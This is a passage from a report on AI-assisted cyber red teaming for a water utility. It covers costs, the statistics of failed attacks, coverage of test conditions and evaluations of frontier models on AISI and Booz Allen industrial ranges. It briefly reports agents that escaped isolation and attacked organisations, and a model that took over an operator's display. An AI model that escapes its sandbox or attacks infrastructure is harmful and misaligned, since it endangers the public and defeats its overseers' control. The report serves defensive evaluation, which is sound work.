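The formula omits the cost of building the range. If two experts at $15,000 a month each spent five months building Zero Energy, their work cost $150,000. That is about $6,500 for each of the 23 runs the Astra models completed, nearly 40 times the token cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run. Spread over a thousand runs, it would be $150 a run. Cheap agents therefore make a range a better investment, but only if its owner can use it often.

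It also omits isolation, which takes skilled work. Mistakes in isolation can be very costly, as they were for the organisations that escaped agents attacked in 2026. Someone then has to check that each success is real, and the owner has to fix whatever the agent exploited. In a plant, that may mean replacing decades-old equipment.

An AI defender has a different cost problem because it has to run all year. GPT-6.2 Astra used about $11 of tokens an hour on Zero Energy. At that rate, a defender running around the clock would cost about $96,000 a year. The Army has noticed this risk. Lawrence reports that Wayne Sok told suppliers it would be a problem if a pilot looked great and then ended with an inflated bill.

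### Cheap attacks, expensive repairs

Here are two versions of an invented budget for one exercise at Fernhollow, with staff and consultants at $1,000 a day. The attackers find the same number of real flaws in both.

| Part | Human attackers | AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Testbed and isolation | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| Attack time | $40,000 | $7,000 |
| Defenders' time | $12,000 | $12,000 |
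| Triage | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Repair | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Retest | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| **Total** | **$170,000** | **$152,000** |

The attack becomes 83% cheaper, but the whole exercise becomes only 11% cheaper. If the agent found twice as many real flaws, repairs would cost $100,000 and the total would rise to $202,000, so Fernhollow would get more security per dollar but need a larger budget.

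In AISI's cloud test, a model found a serious flaw for less than £150, which is good evidence that cheap runs help. Agents also make repetition affordable. A utility that has to pay a human team for every retest may skip some, whereas an agent can repeat an attack after each change to the detector. If automation takes over the routine attacks, the few remaining experts can spend their time on the difficult ones, as DOT&E has wanted since fiscal 2021.

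The evidence that the shortage moves to sorting and repairing flaws is at least as strong. In the same cloud test, source-code review looked cheap until engineers had to separate real flaws from false ones. Repairs were a problem before AI agents existed. One weapon programme in GAO's 2018 report had corrected only 1 of 20 known vulnerabilities, so finding flaws faster would have done little to help it.

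The Army's fiscal 2026 budget request shows the same tension. It proposed to stop funding a red team that tested new technology and to concentrate on repairing known vulnerabilities, according to HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a summary of the budget documents. This would make sense if findings were arriving faster than engineers could deal with them. But the whole budget line would fall from $10.1 million to $6.4 million, so the change looks partly like an ordinary cut. The Army has a separate contingency fund for urgent cyber repairs, which HigherGov's *Brigade Analysis Integration and Evaluation* describes. If the Army stops looking for new flaws, its list of known ones will become less accurate every time a system changes.

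Red teaming could become much cheaper overall if AI can also do the triage and repairs. That might be possible in an office network or a cloud platform, where a program can write a patch, test it on a copy and install it the same day. At a waterworks, an agent could sort the findings and draft a new configuration, but a person still has to wait for the outage, drive to the pumping station and check that the pump runs. As attacks become cheaper, plants will probably be short of engineers rather than red teamers for some years.

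### What a small utility can buy

The Pentagon requested about $15.1 billion for cyberspace activities in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request*. GAO (2025) found that the Pentagon has about 61,000 military and civilian cyber personnel and more than 9,500 contractors across almost 440 organisations. Fernhollow has one security analyst. A defence ministry can build its own ranges and keep a red team on a network for six months, although even the Pentagon can't hire as many experts as it wants.

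Fernhollow can borrow some of what it can't afford to build:

- CISA's tabletop scenario on AI incidents, MITRE's catalogues and the GridEx materials would reduce the cost of preparation.
- CISA holds exercises on PNNL's scale-model treatment plant, which could take the place of a testbed.
- The Department of Energy's Mjölnir and Stormbreaker testbeds can run adversarial tests on AI models, though they are meant for energy systems, and a water company would have to ask whether it could use them.
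- CISA's remaining red team helps infrastructure operators, but a utility of Fernhollow's size may have to wait a long time for a place.

Utilities could also share costs with each other. If ten companies with similar equipment split the cost of a $400,000 testbed equally, each would pay $40,000. If testing found a flaw in a product they all use, the vendor could fix it once for all of them. The testbed would not exactly match any one company's plant, so each company would still have to check the findings against its own settings and install the fixes.

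If Fernhollow has $60,000 for the year, it could spend $10,000 on the search for modems, $2,000 on a tabletop exercise, and $20,000 on two outside testers for two weeks, who would start their attack from an office laptop. It should reserve the remaining $28,000 for repairs before the testers arrive, so that it has money to fix the weaknesses they find.

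## What the results say about attacks that were not tried

If Fernhollow's two outside testers get from an office laptop to the edge of the control network, the utility knows that a route existed from that starting point during that fortnight. If they fail, the utility learns only that two people could not get there in two weeks by the routes they thought of. A real attacker may have more time and other ideas.

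### How much a failure rules out

Suppose an AI agent attacks the Fernhollow testbed ten times, each time on a clean copy, and never succeeds. If its true chance of success is *p* per run, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. A true rate of 40% would produce ten failures only 0.6% of the time, so Fernhollow can more or less rule it out. A rate of 20% would produce them 11% of the time, which is too often to dismiss. The usual cut-off is 5%:

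(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

This 26% is called a one-sided 95% upper bound. The same reasoning gives bounds for other results:

| Successes | Runs | True success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Up to 26% |
| 0 | 59 | Up to 5% |
| 0 | 299 | Up to 1% |
| 3 | 10 | About 7% to 65% (two-sided) |
| 12 | 12 | At least 78% |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests. It does not mean that Fernhollow is 95% likely to be secure.

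Ten failed runs therefore don't rule out a dangerous success rate. If the true rate is 26%, an attacker who can try five times without being noticed will get in 78% of the time. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 failed runs. If each run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the total would be about $50,000, and doing the runs one after another would take more than six months. Even a 1% rate matters when many utilities are alike. An attacker with a 1% chance at each of 100 plants would break into at least one 63% of the time.

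### Attackers who learn from failure

These bounds assume that the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. Repeated runs of one agent on clean copies come fairly close to this, so 26% is a reasonable upper bound on the chance that an eleventh run of the same agent would succeed. The bound is not reliable for a different attacker. If the agent always prefers the same plan, and the same firewall rule always blocks it, the ten runs have mostly tested that one rule.

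A real attacker also remembers what went wrong. In Booz Allen's industrial tests, models that hit an obstacle often switched methods or found another route. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes one model that edited the wrong version of the operators' display. After the edit had no effect, the model looked for the version in use, rebuilt its attack and took over the control-room screen.

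An attacker with a 5% chance on every attempt succeeds within five attempts 23% of the time. If the attacker learns from each failure and the chance rises by five percentage points each time, from 5% to 25%, that figure becomes 56%. Wiping the testbed and the agent's memory between runs keeps the runs comparable, but it also prevents this kind of learning. Fernhollow could let an agent keep its notes through a campaign of ten attempts, but the whole campaign would then count as one trial. A single failed trial would leave the upper bound on a campaign's chance of success at 95%.

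Attackers can also choose when to attack. Fernhollow's detector had a blind spot while two pumping stations were down for maintenance. If that maintenance lasted five and a half days in eighteen months, it took up 1% of the time. A red team that tested the detector at 59 random moments would have a 55% chance of missing the maintenance, and could then report that attacks succeed less than 5% of the time. That would be correct as an average over all moments, but an intruder who waited for the maintenance could succeed every time.

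### Counting the conditions

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper on how AI changes cyber red teaming, notes that it is often unclear how to look for failures that appear only in rare or critical situations. One approach is to list the conditions that might matter and test every combination. Ten yes-or-no conditions at Fernhollow give 1,024 combinations, so testing a single attack under all of them would take almost three years at one combination a day.

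Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every small group of conditions instead of every complete combination. A set of tests that does this is called a covering array. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives an example with four factors that can each take three values. Testing everything would need 81 tests, but ten are enough to include every pair of values. For Fernhollow's ten conditions, six tests are enough:

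| Condition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stations under maintenance | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Storm | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Night shift | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| One tank empty for cleaning | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Detector recently retrained | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Supplier connected remotely | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
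| Chlorine analyser out of service | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Operator assistant offline | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Peak demand | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| New alarm threshold | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each condition is present in three of the last five tests, and no two conditions are present in the same three. So for any two conditions, at least one test has both, at least one has only the first, and at least one has only the second. Both are absent in the first of all the tests.

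The tests in the table cover all four combinations of any two rows, but they must miss at least two of the eight combinations of any three rows because there are only six tests. For example, no test combines maintenance, peak demand and a new alarm threshold, so the tests will not reveal a detector failure that occurs only when all three are present.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations of *t* values that appear in a set, where "valid" excludes impossible combinations, such as a tank that is both empty and overflowing. If all of Fernhollow's combinations are valid, the six tests cover 100% of the two-way combinations (180 of 180), 69% of the three-way ones (660 of 960) and 0.6% of the complete ones (6 of 1,024). "Full coverage" therefore means very little in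 a report that doesn't give *t*.

Small values of *t* work well for ordinary software faults. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites research on real software in which testing all pairs would have detected 70% of faults, all triples 90%, and all groups of six 100%. But those faults were accidental, and an attacker who knows that the defenders test pairs has a reason to look for a failure that needs four conditions. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes that a fault may need more than *t* factors, so it treats covering arrays as a supplement to other methods, such as random sampling.

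The method also needs a short list of values for each factor, which suits AI badly. Fernhollow's detector catches a level reading that is wrong by a metre but misses one that is wrong by 40 centimetres. If the planners only list whether the level is falsified, "yes" or "no", a test with the one-metre error covers "yes", and the dangerous 40-centimetre error appears to have been tested too. Covering arrays are therefore a good way to choose test conditions, but the red team still has to search for the attack within each one.

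### Estimating what both teams missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects their inspectors missed. Two red teams that work separately could do the same with their findings.

Say the first team finds 12 weaknesses at Fernhollow, the second finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's weaknesses, so perhaps it found a third of all of them. The estimated total is

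*N* = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

The teams found 18 different weaknesses between them (12 + 10 − 4), which leaves about 12 that neither found.

The estimate is rough. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared six models and preferred a version by Chapman that corrects for bias in small samples. Here it gives (13 × 11) / 5 − 1, or 27.6, so about 10 unseen weaknesses. Deciding which findings match affects the estimate more than the choice of model does. If engineers conclude that one shared finding is two separate flaws, the overlap falls to 3 and the simple estimate rises to 40. If they match one more pair, it drops to 24.

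More seriously, the simple formula assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. Suppose Fernhollow has 76 weaknesses, 16 easy to find and 60 hard. Each team finds half of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, so on average it reports 8 easy and 3 hard, or 11 in total. The two lists share about 4, nearly all easy. The formula then gives an estimate of about 29 weaknesses, which is 47 too few. Two teams with the same training and scanning software will tend to overlap in this way, which makes their work look more complete than it is. If neither team visits a pumping station, the forgotten modems there do not affect the estimate.

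The error can go the other way. If one team searches the stations and the other searches the office network, they may find no weaknesses in common. The formula then divides by zero, even though the plant may not have an unusual number of weaknesses.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested these models on documents with known defects, which software professionals at NASA had inspected. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the models could seriously underestimate the total number of defects. El Emam and Laitenberger's later result is more favourable partly because they asked the easier question of whether to inspect again, which a model can answer correctly even when its estimate of the total is wrong. But their evidence came from simulations in which they set the chance of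 finding each defect, and nobody knows those chances for a red team.

For Fernhollow, the estimate of 30 weaknesses means that the teams found 60% of them. That is enough if management requires 57%, the average effectiveness of code inspections that El Emam and Laitenberger used as one threshold, but not if it requires 70%, their stricter threshold. Since the estimate is probably too low, hiring a third team with different methods would be safer. Another option is to plant ten known weaknesses on the testbed and count how many the team finds, but this is also biased because planted defects tend to be easier to find than natural ones, as Briand and colleagues note.

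**Findings that appear only once.** Another method estimates how likely the next attack is to reveal something new, without estimating a total. If an agent's 40 successful runs used nine routes, and three of those routes appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next success uses a new route is 3/40, or 7.5%. *STADS* (2018) applies this idea to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. The method also helps when no attack has succeeded, because a tester can count new behaviour even if nothing has crashed. If an agent has never overflowed Fernhollow's tank but last night reached a machine that no earlier run had reached, it has probably not finished searching.

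Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use the same fraction to estimate the share of a program's users who will meet a defect that testing missed. They call it a conservative upper bound, but this is true only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, samples of 25 reports gave an average estimate of 29%, against a true figure of 28%, but the estimate reached the true value in only 53% of samples. So Fernhollow could not treat 7.5% as a limit, as it can 26%.

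Their method also weights each defect by how many users encounter it, so ten flaws in an obscure menu matter less than one on the sign-in screen. That is sensible for a developer deciding whether to release a program, but an attacker may look in the obscure menu because so few people use it.

There may be no finite total of undiscovered vulnerabilities to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply is essentially unlimited. His argument starts from a proof that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of its behaviour, such as being free of a certain kind of flaw. Because nobody will ever find every flaw, he recommends spending on fast patches and resilient systems.

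This argument is persuasive for something like a SCADA server, which runs a lot of software and accepts network input, but less so for a float switch wired to a bell, which runs no software. If Spring is right, the figure of 30 is best read as the number of weaknesses that teams like these could find in the time they had. That is still useful for deciding whether to keep looking, but reporting it as the total number of weaknesses in the plant would be misleading.

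### How results go out of date

Any bound on the risk from untried attacks applies only to the version of the attacker that was tested. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy range, but the Astra models then solved it in every completed run. According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Fakti.bg reports that the NCSC has urged organisations to review cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier.

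An AI attacker can also improve without a new product name. AISI points out that a later version of Mythos Preview changed its estimates considerably, including on Cooling Tower, which went from unsolved to 3 successes in 10 runs. By itself, a change from none in ten to three in ten would be weak evidence of improvement, because a constant success rate of 15% would produce no successes in ten runs about 20% of the time and three or more about 18% of the time. However, the same version also did better on the other range.

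An upper bound on an attacker's success rate may not hold when the same attacker has a larger token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its shorter cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones on less than 30 million. A laboratory could therefore have run 100 attacks on that range at 10 million tokens each, seen them all fail, and calculated an upper bound of 3% on the success rate. That bound would have been valid for the 10-million-token budget but a terrible guide to larger ones. With the same billion tokens, the laboratory could have made ten runs at 100 million each, a budget at which the later Mythos Preview completed six out of ten.

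AISI recommends reporting results as a curve over the token budget. If performance is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Extra tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work. An agent can easily tell whether a login succeeded, but it may not know whether a false reading deceived an operator. A larger budget might therefore help it more in Fernhollow's office network than in the control room.

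These trends can give a rough estimate of how long a red-team result will hold. AISI estimates that the best models, with 50 million tokens per task, succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert about 14 hours. If the easiest attack on Fernhollow takes an expert 56 hours, that task length is two doublings away. At AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, models would reach it in a little over nine months, before the next annual test. This is a crude extrapolation from self-contained tasks to a defended plant. It could also underestimate the pace of progress, because AISI finds a steeper trend at larger token budgets than at the small one used for the 4.7-month estimate.

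AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Fernhollow should therefore keep running its old attacking agent when it adopts the latest one. Otherwise, an attack that used to work could drop out of the tests without anyone having fixed the weakness.

Test results also go out of date when defenders change their systems. Fernhollow's March test of its detector was worthless by June because the alarm threshold had been doubled, and a new modem could open a route that no earlier tester could use. A patch may also close the route that a successful attack used, but the red team has to try the attack again to find out.

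Two tests of the same attacker can produce different results. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets", although the same model solved AISI's hardened Zero Energy range. Both findings can be right because the targets and conditions were different, and "hardened" does not refer to a fixed level of defence. A null result should therefore be reported with the versions, settings, budget and starting access used in the test, and a list of changes that would require a new one.

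### Is it enough to test the worst outcomes?

One could reasonably argue that most of the 1,024 combinations don't matter. Fernhollow could tolerate an overflowing tank, but not badly disinfected water reaching 200,000 people. On this view, it should focus on the few outcomes it cannot accept, as in INL's method, and stop worrying about coverage.

A defence at a choke point can stop attacks that nobody has tried. The second chlorine analyser proposed for Fernhollow would work whether the intruder came in through a modem, a stolen password or a method not yet invented. In Booz Allen's test, one SCADA gateway had live, logged-in connections to fourteen industrial devices. Securing that gateway would be worth more than testing each device once, because it would remove a shared route to all fourteen.

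Real attacks are also concentrated in a few routes. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC's annual report found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or exploitation of remote services. But each of these categories covers many variants, the figure doesn't measure damage, and about one incident in eight began some other way.

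The argument is weaker for drawing up the list of worst outcomes, because attackers have caused serious harm through systems that many planners would have left off it. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* mentions a French case in which hackers manipulated supermarket refrigerators to spoil food and start fires.

Smaller harms can also add up to more than the worst one. If an event that would cost Fernhollow $50 million has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. Fifty lesser events, each with a 2% annual chance of costing $100,000, would add $100,000 a year. Fernhollow might still give priority to the first, because money doesn't fully measure the harm of poisoning customers, but the others aren't trivial.

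The mathematics of null results also shows that repeating one attack gives a tighter bound on its success rate, while trying many different attacks can reveal more weaknesses. With 30 runs, Fernhollow could attack the chlorine system 30 times or try 30 scenarios once each. Thirty failed attacks on the chlorine system would put an upper bound of about 10% on that attacker's success rate. One failed attack in each of 30 scenarios would leave a bound of 95% on each. But if attacks in five of the 30 scenarios had a 90% chance of success, the broad test would find four or five of those weaknesses, and the concentrated test would find one at most.

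Broad testing is therefore better at finding easily exploited weaknesses, while repeated testing gives better evidence that a particular attack is hard. A plant that has never had a red team probably has several such weaknesses, so it should start with broad testing. Once it has fixed the obvious ones, there is a much stronger case for concentrating on the worst outcomes. Even then, 30 failed attacks on the chlorine system are weaker evidence of safety than tests showing that a valve closes whenever engineers feed the second analyser badly treated water, provided that someone has also checked for a bypass pipe.

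Fernhollow should still keep a few runs for scenarios drawn at random from outside its list, since a serious success there would mean the list was incomplete. Eight such runs without a serious success would be only mildly reassuring, because that result would still be compatible with nearly a third of the unlisted scenarios leading to serious harm.
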